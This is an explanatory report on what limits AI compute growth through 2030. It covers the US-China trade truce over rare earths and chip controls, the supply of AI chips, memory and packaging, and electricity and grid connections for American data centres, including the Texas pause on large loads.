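The US and China had already extended the truce before their leaders met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September that it would continue past its original deadline of 10 November to 10 January, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). On 9 November China's Commerce Ministry formally extended its suspension of the October controls to the same date, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The two leaders did not extend the truce again at the summit. US Trade Representative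 Jamieson Greer confirmed this the next day and said that China must send more rare earths, and faster, before another extension, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026).

The summit produced little else on trade. China's official account did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Trump asked Xi to buy more from American farmers. A joint Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days earlier, and its working group on agriculture was due to meet soon, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). A plan from September called for each country to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. A week after the summit, China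 was still urging the United States to carry it out, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reports.

On 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January. The next day the United States proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, which could rise to 40 percent if talks fail. Greer said that the 20 percent rate was within the existing understanding with China. In Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*, Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said that the threat of higher tariffs was meant to secure minerals and farm purchases.

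According to another aktiencheck.de article, *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), China announced on 30 November that exports of certain robots and their parts would require licences from 29 December, and controls on some AI and biotechnology products may follow. China had threatened countermeasures against the American rule on renting chips abroad, but the article does not connect the robot controls to that rule. The truce was still in force in early December. Trump and Xi planned to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and an extension of the truce seemed the most likely outcome.

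### Deterrence with an expiry date

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a harmful response. Each government can harm the other, since China needs American-designed chips and the United States needs Chinese minerals. The best evidence that this restrains them is that both agreed in Busan to suspend export rules they had announced weeks earlier. Schelling, the economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, would have called part of this compellence, because China made the United States undo something it had already done.

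The events of November 2026 are more ambiguous. The threat of a mineral cut-off did not stop the United States from restricting chip rental. China said the restriction broke an understanding between the two leaders, yet extended its minerals suspension five days after the rule took effect. It may have feared losing the rest of the truce, or been saving its response for Miami. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned to keep its promises step by step. By that account, slow shipments preserve leverage without openly ending the truce.

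Dependence on a rival's minerals restrains a government only while that dependence lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new chip restriction is worth 10 to the United States, and that American officials see a 50 percent chance that China would respond by cutting off minerals, which would do 30 in damage. The expected loss is 15, so they don't impose the restriction. If new refineries reduce the damage from a cut-off to 15, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and they impose it, even though China's threat hasn't changed.

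Both governments are trying to reduce their dependence on each other, as China did by blocking the H200. In the United States, MP Materials is expanding its refining and magnet-making, and USA Rare Earth began large shipments from a Brazilian mine in October 2026 under a deal backed by the US government, according to *USAR, CRML, UAMY, MP Stocks Drop Premarket* (Kumaresan, 2026). Trump has also ordered the Pentagon, from 1 January 2027, to stop granting routine exceptions for Chinese minerals in weapons.

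Progress is slow enough for deterrence to last some years. The Pentagon has told contractors that it will allow exceptions after January, according to Interfax, a Russian news agency citing Bloomberg. The contractors had warned that they could not otherwise deliver missiles and engines needed for the conflict with Iran. Trump said in November that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within 10 months. That is hard to believe, because American firms hit by the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 took an average of three years to find a new Asian supplier, according to research described in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026). Those firms were mostly buying goods that other factories already made, which is easier than building a refinery.

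The truce can delay the development of alternatives to Chinese minerals. American producers need buyers who will commit to higher prices, and buyers have less reason to do so when Chinese supplies seem secure. By late November 2026, shares in four companies developing minerals outside China had fallen 28 to 56 percent for the year. But a two-month truce offers little security, and Mint notes that companies that have paid to find new suppliers may keep them even after restrictions ease. Repeated short extensions may therefore push companies away from Chinese minerals more than a long truce would. Greer said the United States had considered three to six months, while China wanted longer, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* (2026).

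"Trade war" describes most of this better than "arms race". The two sides are clearly responding to each other, but they are using tariffs and licences, and their demands include soybean purchases. The bans on supplying each other's armed forces do have military aims, but neither they nor the mineral controls amount to a build-up in Wallace's sense.

The effort to end each country's dependence on the other fits the security dilemma more closely. A rare earth refinery in Texas makes the United States less vulnerable to a cut-off, but it also weakens China's main means of responding to the next chip control. A Chinese chip factory likewise weakens American leverage. Either government could decide to use its leverage before losing it, even if neither intended its new factories as a threat.

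## Making AI chips: processors, packaging and memory

Neither the United States nor China can quickly end its dependence on the other, partly because a chip factory takes years to build. The delay also limits the largest American technology companies, which in 2025 and 2026 wanted more AI chips than the industry could make. Offering to pay more did little to raise production.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, describes the supply chain in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The main steps are lithography, processor manufacturing, packaging and memory, and one to three companies dominate each.

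### Lithography and processors

The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes machines that print with it. One of these machines weighs 165 tons. The investment newsletter *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence* (capitalregimeintelligence, 2026) reports that ASML plans to raise its capacity to build EUV and older lithography machines by about 30 percent in 2027.

If ASML delivered 30 percent more machines a year, chip production would not rise by 30 percent, because each year's deliveries only add to the machines chipmakers already own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chipmakers own 300 machines. If ASML delivers 50 more in a year, their capacity grows by 17 percent. If it delivers 65, their capacity grows by 22 percent.

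TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres (nm), and newer generations have smaller numbers. Nvidia's H100 and later Blackwell chips use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, while the newer Rubin chips use its 3 nm process.

TSMC used about 70 percent of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). Since late 2025 it has used around 100 percent and sometimes more, partly by delaying maintenance. In November 2025 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand for advanced capacity was about three times what TSMC could supply. By the spring of 2026, customers had booked all of its 2 nm capacity through 2028, as well as an entire factory in Arizona that TSMC had not yet started to build.

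CNAS estimates that building a new chip factory takes two to four years, sometimes longer, while the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimates three to five. Much of that time is spent building the clean rooms, where a single speck of dust can ruin a chip.

### Why chipmakers held back

TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and in 2024 than in 2022, although the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had set off a rush for AI chips. They had just been through a shortage followed by a glut. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, car and electronics companies cancelled chip orders, then could not get their places in the queue back. Many customers later ordered more than they needed, to be sure of getting enough. Chipmakers expanded to meet those orders and ended up with idle capacity and heavy losses.

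If a factory takes three years to build, one started in early 2026, when the shortage was obvious, will open in 2029, and only one started in early 2023 would have been ready by early 2026. TSMC is now investing near the top of its planned range of $52 billion to $56 billion, CEPA reports. Wei still says he is "very nervous" about whether the demand is real. He has reason to be, because a company that loses interest in AI can stop ordering chips, but TSMC would still have to pay for its factories.

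For several years, AI companies obtained more processors by outbidding smartphone makers for existing manufacturing capacity. They can afford to, because the parts of an H200 cost about $3,480 by Epoch AI's estimate, while Nvidia launched the similar H100 at about $34,000. But TSMC also reserves capacity for reliable, long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. It reportedly refused more capacity to Nvidia and to Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips.

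### Packaging

TSMC also does nearly all the advanced packaging for leading AI chips. Analysts estimate that it could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase. They expect 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026.

Packaging has therefore become less of an obstacle. Adding packaging capacity can also take less time than building a processor factory. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, planned to start building a $13 billion packaging and testing plant in April 2026 and finish it by the end of 2027.

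Packaging can still limit chip production, though. CNAS reports that a shortage of CoWoS capacity led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. A failed package is also expensive, because the manufacturer has to throw away the processor and memory attached to it.

### High-bandwidth memory

Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM. SK Hynix has about 57 percent of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026), and Samsung and Micron have most of the rest. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary working memory (DRAM).

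Each new AI chip also carries more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes and its B300 has 288. The wafer area used for one B300's memory could instead have produced about 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 54 to 72 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Manufacturers used to meet rising demand partly by fitting more memory onto each wafer, but progress has stalled over the past decade, so they now need more factories.

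Those factories take years to build. In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said that adding wafer capacity takes at least four to five years. Samsung expects to open its next large plant by 2028, and Micron expects no output before 2028 from the HBM plant it is planning in Hiroshima.

### Epoch AI's component study

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) provides the best public evidence on which part is scarcest. It covers chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. The companies do not publish how many of each chip they make, so Epoch AI works it out from their accounts.

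Epoch AI estimates how many chips a company sold by dividing its chip revenue by an estimated average price. For example, if a company earned $30 billion from chips that sell for $30,000 on average, it sold a million of them. But a company may report one revenue figure for several kinds of chip, so Epoch AI has to assume how sales were split between them.

The parts go into a chip weeks before it is sold. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the processor wafer about 10 weeks before the sale and starts packaging about eight weeks before it. Eight weeks is roughly two-thirds of a quarter, so Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory to the quarter before the sale.

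Next it adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, dividing the value of this unsold stock by the cost of each chip's parts. Nvidia's write-off of $1.9 billion of H20 chips, after the United States required a licence for them in April 2025, provides a check on this method. Epoch AI's cost estimate implies that the write-off covered 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. Finally, to estimate demand for parts, it multiplies the number of chips by the parts each one needs, with an allowance for waste.

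Epoch AI estimates the total supply of each part separately. For processors, it divides TSMC's revenue by the price of a wafer. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 each is about 400,000 wafers. If TSMC has 90 percent of the market, world production was about 445,000. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put TSMC's output for the quarter slightly lower, at 385,000. For HBM, Epoch AI divides a supplier's HBM revenue by its market share, and for packaging it uses analysts' estimates of capacity.

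In 2025 the four companies took about 90 percent of the world's HBM by value, up from 66 percent in 2024. They took about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10 percent of its advanced processor wafers. A shorter analysis by Epoch AI, with somewhat different assumptions, puts the first two above 90 percent and the third at about 12. The quarterly figures show packaging easing as memory tightened:

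| Share taken by the four companies | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Third quarter 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 86% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 92% | 97% |

Epoch AI concludes that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory then took its place and will probably remain the bottleneck through 2027. It expects processors to become a more serious problem over the next few years, as AI chips move to the 3 nm process.

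To estimate the uncertainty in *AI Chip Components*, Epoch AI ran its model 10,000 times with randomly varied inputs and reported the range that contains 90 percent of the results. It estimates that memory made up 63 percent of what the four companies spent on chip components in late 2025. The range is 60 to 67 percent if only the cost of memory is uncertain, and 54 to 73 percent if every cost is at its least favourable extreme. In about 5 percent of the simulations, the four companies used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced.

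The annual figures are more reliable than the quarterly ones. The 97 percent figure for late 2025 depends heavily on Nvidia's inventory in late January 2026, some of which may have been made that month.

A more basic limitation is that a large share doesn't prove a shortage. Hardly anyone except the makers of AI chips uses HBM, so these companies would take most of it even if it were plentiful. US export controls also caused part of the rise by leaving more of a limited supply for American companies. Samsung sent an estimated seven million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before the controls took effect, and Chinese demand then collapsed. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three suppliers had sold nearly everything they could make, and that customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and ASML machines.

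### The memory shortage of 2026

When memory makers moved production to HBM, they made less DRAM for everyone else. According to CNAS, some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, and prices of flash memory, which stores data long-term, by more than 300 percent. In February 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that combined DRAM and storage-drive prices would rise by 130 percent by the end of the year. It expected this to reduce shipments of personal computers by 10.4 percent and of smartphones by 8.4 percent.

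SK Hynix's accounts show that the memory shortage has little to do with a lack of money. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80 percent. It plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in capacity in 2026, less than half of that quarter's profit. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from gains on a stake in another company.

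Repeated overbuilding in past booms explains some of this caution. It helped reduce the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. But those three may also be in no hurry to end a shortage that brings them such margins.

SK Hynix now says the memory shortage could last through 2030. In July, its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted in CNA's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027* (2026) that demand would exceed the company's capacity even beyond 2030. A seller of memory benefits if customers believe this, because they will sign long contracts at high prices. By October, SK Hynix had long-term agreements for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028.

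Those contracts make a shortage over the next two years more credible, although customers also ordered too much during the pandemic. UBS, a bank that does not sell memory, expected a DRAM shortage until at least the second quarter of 2028, according to TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* (2026). The case for a shortage in 2029 and 2030 is much weaker, because new plants will have opened by then and nobody knows how much AI companies will want to buy. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, as investors worried that AI spending would slow.

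The planned expansion is modest compared with recent growth in demand. South Korea wants to double its memory production capacity within five years, or about 15 percent growth a year. The total bandwidth of HBM in AI chips has been growing more than fourfold a year, according to CNAS. Faster memory designs account for some of that growth, but the rest has to come from more wafers.

### Chips as the limit in 2026

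CNAS argues that the main limit on AI computing shifted from electricity in 2024 and 2025 to chip production in 2026. It expected chips to remain the limit for at least another year. Wei said in January that TSMC's processor wafers were the bottleneck, while OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said in March that memory was. Both could be right, because companies have different contracts. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025.

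CNAS also found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, even though older chips normally get cheaper as better ones appear. This is good evidence that compute is scarce, but it doesn't show why, because the rent also covers the building and the power connection, and a shortage of either would raise it. The orders TSMC refused and the price of memory are better evidence that chips are the constraint.

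Expecting an electricity shortage can also lead to a chip shortage. Companies that doubt they will have enough electricity to run more chips order fewer of them, and chipmakers respond to the lower demand by building less capacity. If the electricity then arrives sooner than expected, there are too few chips to use it.

The shortage strengthens the American case for export controls. CNAS argues that a chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies. It cites an example from March 2026, when Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin chips for American customers after H200 sales to China stalled. The exchange is probably not one for one, because the two chips use different processes and amounts of memory. But during a shortage, a control that slows China also helps American buyers. A government might adopt the control for either reason, so it is weaker evidence that officials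 value a lead over China more than America's own gain.

### Why the largest training runs can keep growing

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 before the memory shortage, found that limits on chip production were significant. However, they would probably not stop the largest models from continuing to grow at current rates until 2030, if investment continued. The report cited an analysis in which developers could train a model in 2030 with 100,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Growth at existing rates would require only 10,000 times as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, but listed chip manufacturing among the limits on which evidence was thin.

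A severe chip shortage would not necessarily stop the largest training run, because that run uses only part of the world's chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need about two million chips if past trends continue. That would be between 1 and 27 percent of world production that year, which could be anywhere from 7.4 million to 144 million chips. A company rich enough to buy two million chips could build the machine even if other buyers could not get any.

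Supply can also grow during a shortage. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Part of this growth comes from performance per chip, which has improved about 1.6-fold a year. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second.

The compute used for the largest training runs has been growing even faster, about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of new computing power would double every year. If that share were 1 percent in 2025, it would reach 32 percent in 2030 and pass 100 percent in 2032. If it were 4 percent in 2025, it would pass 100 percent in 2030. The biggest runs can therefore grow faster than chip supply for some years by taking a larger share of it, but after that they can grow only as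 fast as the supply does.

The 2026 edition also cites forecasts that the compute for the largest runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits. Over five years, this slower growth works out to 2.6-fold a year, almost exactly the recent growth of chip supply, so the largest run would hardly need a bigger share of the chips.

Developers can also reassign chips they already use. Most of their spending on compute goes to research and development rather than final training runs. A developer that uses a tenth of its chips for its largest run could double the run by giving up one experiment in nine. It could also serve fewer customers. In March 2026, Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours because demand was too high. Both choices have drawbacks, since experiments lead to better methods and customers bring in the money for more chips.

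Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest buyers of AI chips, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Everyone else's share fell from 37 to 29 percent, although their compute still grew almost fourfold if the total grew 2.5-fold a year.

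## Electricity for American data centres

The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that, on average, American data centres used about 20 GW and the country's power stations produced 477 GW. AI companies nevertheless complain of a shortage, because they need a great deal of electricity in one place by a certain date.

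The claim that power is the bottleneck can mean that the country cannot generate enough electricity, that a particular site has to wait for a connection, or that electricity costs more. People often use evidence for one of these to support another. For example, a two-year wait in Texas or a higher bill in Virginia doesn't show that the country cannot generate enough electricity.

### What a gigawatt can run

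Nvidia's GB200 system puts 72 of its B200 chips in one rack, which draws about 120 kilowatts. The site needs more power for cooling and for losses in its own equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) normally assumes that the whole site draws 1.2 times as much as its computers at peak if a company like Google or Amazon runs it, and 1.4 times as much otherwise. For an efficient site that draws 1 GW in total:

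1,000 MW ÷ 1.2 ≈ 833 MW for the computers

833 MW ÷ 0.12 MW per rack ≈ 6,940 racks

6,940 racks × 72 ≈ 500,000 chips

With the less efficient ratio, the site can run about 430,000. Storage and the network between racks reduce both figures a little.

A gigawatt would run about 630,000 H100s or 500,000 B200s. By the measure in the US export rules, a B200 is about 2.3 times as powerful as an H100, so 500,000 B200s equal 1.1 million H100s. A company that cannot get more electricity can therefore nearly double its computing power by replacing H100s with B200s, if it can get the newer chips.

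Companies will also pay a lot to avoid waiting. Suppose that the 500,000 chips and their servers cost $20 billion and lose their value evenly over five years, or $4 billion a year. Running the site constantly uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which costs $526 million at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. If generating power on site doubles that price, the extra cost over five years is $2.6 billion, about as much value as the chips lose in eight months of standing idle. A company facing a two-year wait for the grid should therefore pay the extra cost. The case for doing so is much weaker if the chips are late too, because they would not be standing idle.

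### What holds up a site

Before a large customer connects, the grid operator has to check that power lines and generators can supply it at peak demand, and that the grid will keep working if some equipment fails. Projects wait for this study in an interconnection queue. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, had a system designed for 40 to 50 projects. In June 2026 the state approved a combined study called Batch Zero for customers of at least 75 megawatts.

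Batch Zero will allocate power to each project it studies for each year from 2028 to 2032, according to *ERCOT Update*, a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive (Vegas, 2026). The results were scheduled for April 2027. Developers who missed Batch Zero have to wait for another batch, which should open in the summer of 2027, and the final plan for new transmission lines is due that autumn.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies. Large transformers, which change the voltage between the lines and the site, took an average of 128 weeks to arrive in mid-2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. By late 2025 GE Vernova, one of three main makers of large gas turbines, had almost none left to sell for delivery before 2029. These waits overlap, so getting a transformer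 a year early doesn't help if the line isn't ready.

Very large data centres also create a problem that extra power stations would not solve. When a fault on the grid makes the voltage dip, a data centre may protect its computers by switching to batteries at once. Generators then produce more than the remaining customers are using, which can destabilise the grid. According to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, ERCOT warned in June 2026 that four groups of large customers could cause a sudden loss of more than 3.2 GW of demand. Developers must now submit a computer model of how their site would behave. In a presentation to state regulators, ERCOT (2026) said it had reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18 percent acceptable the first time.

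A developer can avoid much of this by generating its own power. The largest projects announced in 2025 were campuses of several gigawatts that developers planned to run without any grid connection, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Such campuses still need turbines, a gas supply and air-pollution permits.

### Colossus

The best-known example of on-site generation is Colossus, the data centre that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk founded xAI, an AI company that now belongs to SpaceX. xAI says it installed the first 100,000 chips in a former appliance factory in 122 days. Epoch AI dates that capacity to 2 September 2024 and estimates that it had doubled by February 2025.

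A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 160 megawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per chip including cooling. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the region, did not approve a 150-megawatt supply until November 2024. By then, xAI had brought in gas turbines on trailers.

xAI ran the turbines without an air permit, and local officials accepted that temporary turbines could operate without one for up to 364 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented the civil rights organisation NAACP, argued that federal law required a permit from the start. In spring 2025 it counted 35 turbines at the site. Such turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the nearest neighbourhoods are mostly Black and already had heavy industry. The county approved a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, ten months after Colossus opened, so xAI had gained those months partly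 by putting its neighbours at risk.

Its second site, Colossus 2, is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that in November 2026 it had about 946 megawatts of capacity for its computers alone, more than the 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. By this measure, it was the second-largest AI data centre, after the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes by default that a whole site needs 1.4 times as much power as its computers, so Colossus 2 would need about 1,300 megawatts at peak.

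The order of the two is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates the power of many sites from satellite images of their cooling equipment, and expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that means roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts. The ranking can also change if sites are compared by computing capacity instead of electricity. On that measure, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) still called Colossus 2 the world's largest in November. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had projected that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, 14 times as much as the leading sites of mid-2024.

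The computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened, so electricity probably hasn't stopped the richest companies from building. The growth is weaker evidence about smaller companies, which may lack the money for their own power stations. Some companies can also rent computing capacity from a rival that already has power. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of the first Colossus.

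xAI's method may be difficult to repeat on a large scale. A few early buyers can find spare turbines, but if every developer wants them, the wait for turbines replaces the wait for the grid.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections. He wrote that the audit was meant to keep the grid "stable and reliable", and complained that some data centres had not answered a state survey about water and electricity, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). On the same day ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, stopped allowing data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power. It also paused Batch Zero, its first group study of large users' requests to connect.

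During the pause, factories and other large customers could still connect to the grid, as could data centres below 75 megawatts. In April Texas had 157 planned data centres and cryptocurrency mines of between 25 and 75 megawatts, with a combined demand of about 8.8 gigawatts. The law firm Beatty & Wozniak points out that the directive did not ban construction. A site with no grid connection also did not need ERCOT's permission to start operating.

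The most direct effect was on 17 large projects that had completed every other step and were due to start by the end of 2026. ERCOT estimated their combined peak demand over five years at 6.6 GW. That could power about 3.3 million B200s, though some of these projects may be cryptocurrency mines and none would have needed its full supply immediately. A political decision held up these 17 projects, and more generators or transformers would not have let them start.

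To protect later projects from a longer delay, ERCOT got the regulators' agreement to let some of them enter its quarterly stability studies before the audit ended. Developers hoped to start six projects, totalling about 2 GW, in early 2027, and up to 17 more, totalling 6.9 GW, that spring. Without the exception, these projects would have missed those dates even if the audit had gone well.

Abbott added a second halt on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November. This ended only the permit halt, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, although it led to reports that Texas had lifted its freeze. As of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT was approving large data centres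 again.

The first Texas data-centre permit after the halt apparently went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at its Starbase site. Kern (2026) argues in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the projects still going ahead have their own power and a customer. The largest data centre in Texas, which OpenAI uses in Abilene, seems to have kept growing during the halt. Oracle said in September that six of the site's eight buildings were ready, and Epoch AI estimates that the other two started around 1 November, though Oracle has not confirmed this.

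KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the projects in the audit had answered its questions by 3 December. Only six of more than 400 were willing to let ERCOT publish their answers. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December, and its regulators were to discuss the findings a week later. Even if they end the pause, another may follow, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres after she takes office on 19 January.

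### What the 474 gigawatts mean

Abbott's letter said that ERCOT was considering 474 GW of connection requests, about 90 percent of them from data centres. The highest demand the Texas grid has met is a little over 90 GW. Most of these projects will probably never be built, so the requests overstate how much new demand the grid will have to meet.

One reason is that there wouldn't be enough chips to fill them. At 500,000 B200s per gigawatt, the data centres in the queue would hold about 213 million. The Institute for Progress's estimate of chip smuggling implies that American companies planned to produce roughly 7 million AI chips in 2026, so filling the queue would take about 30 years at that rate. The comparison is crude because some of the data centres are for other purposes and future chips will each use more power, but it suggests that the queue is many times larger than the industry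 could plausibly need.

A request also cost little to make, so a developer unsure where it could get power first had reason to apply in several places. A Texas law passed in 2025 now requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests in the state. They must also pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, accept being cut off in an emergency and prove that they control the land. Batch Zero requires financial security of $50,000 per megawatt. The security for a gigawatt is $50 million, which is enough to deter a speculator but only 0.25 percent of the cost of the chips in the earlier example.

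ERCOT's figures become much smaller at each stage. In April 2026 it had requests for 445.8 GW, but developers had submitted no studies for 321 GW of them. Large customers already drawing power accounted for 5.9 GW. In September ERCOT provisionally put 66.4 GW in its firmest category and 127.9 GW in a group that still needed study, and excluded 302.2 GW from Batch Zero. These add up to 496.5 GW, so ERCOT must have counted them on a different basis from the 474 GW.

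Even 66.4 GW is nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand. The queue of proposed power plants, about 463 GW, is an equally unreliable forecast. Only 78 GW of it is gas. Another 162 GW is solar, which produces nothing at night, and 171 GW is batteries, which can only store what other plants generate. Texas could therefore face a local shortage even though most of the queued demand is speculative.

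### Forecasts to 2030

The queue also affects official forecasts. In April 2026 ERCOT's preliminary forecast put peak demand in 2032 at 368 GW, including more than 250 GW from large customers. Vegas said he expected less growth than that. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility regulator, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

The IEA expected the world's data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 GW. ERCOT's figure for large customers in Texas alone is more than twice that. ERCOT's figure is for peak demand two years later and includes customers other than data centres, but these differences are too small to explain the gap. The IEA was more worried about grid connections than about total generation, and warned that grid constraints could delay around a fifth of planned data-centre projects.

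In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030, considering each obstacle separately. Training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
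| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or other data) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays between steps that must happen in order | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be possible. It expected power to become the first limit and chips the second.

Its central estimate is that a training run spread over several sites could use about 8 GW in 2030, but this depends heavily on how electricity is divided among uses and companies. If US data-centre capacity grew by 15 percent a year, it would rise from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and devote 80 percent of its share to one training run. Using several sites avoids the power limit at any one of them, but requires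 extremely fast links because the sites have to exchange results throughout the training.

The 2024 study's forecast for single sites already looks cautious. It projected that campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely to be possible by 2030, but New Carlisle passed 1 GW in 2026, and Microsoft's site in Wisconsin is due to reach about 2.3 GW in 2028. The study also ranked power as a tighter limit than chips. That was wrong for 2026, when chips were scarcer than power according to the Center for a New American Security, but it may yet be right for 2030.

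Later estimates of the power needed are similar. In a white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW in June 2030 if past growth continued, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI contributed to all three estimates and extended similar trends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

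Sixteen gigawatts is about 3 percent of average American electricity production, so total supply is unlikely to prevent a training run of that size. Forecasts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also show no hard energy limit before 2030, though energy bottlenecks could still slow progress. Epoch AI estimated that powering the chips would cost around 40 percent as much as the chips themselves, and that a company willing to pay could have new gas or solar plants within three to five years of deciding to expand. On that timeline, a company that decides in late 2026 would have its power between late 2029 and late 2031, possibly too late for a training run in 2030.

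Some grid operators do project a supply shortage. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power stations in advance to be available at times of peak demand. In its December 2025 auction, it bought 6.6 GW less than its target for the year starting in June 2027. PJM would still have about 15 percent more capacity than its expected peak demand, instead of the 20 percent it wanted. It would have enough power on ordinary days, but blackouts would be more likely in extreme conditions.

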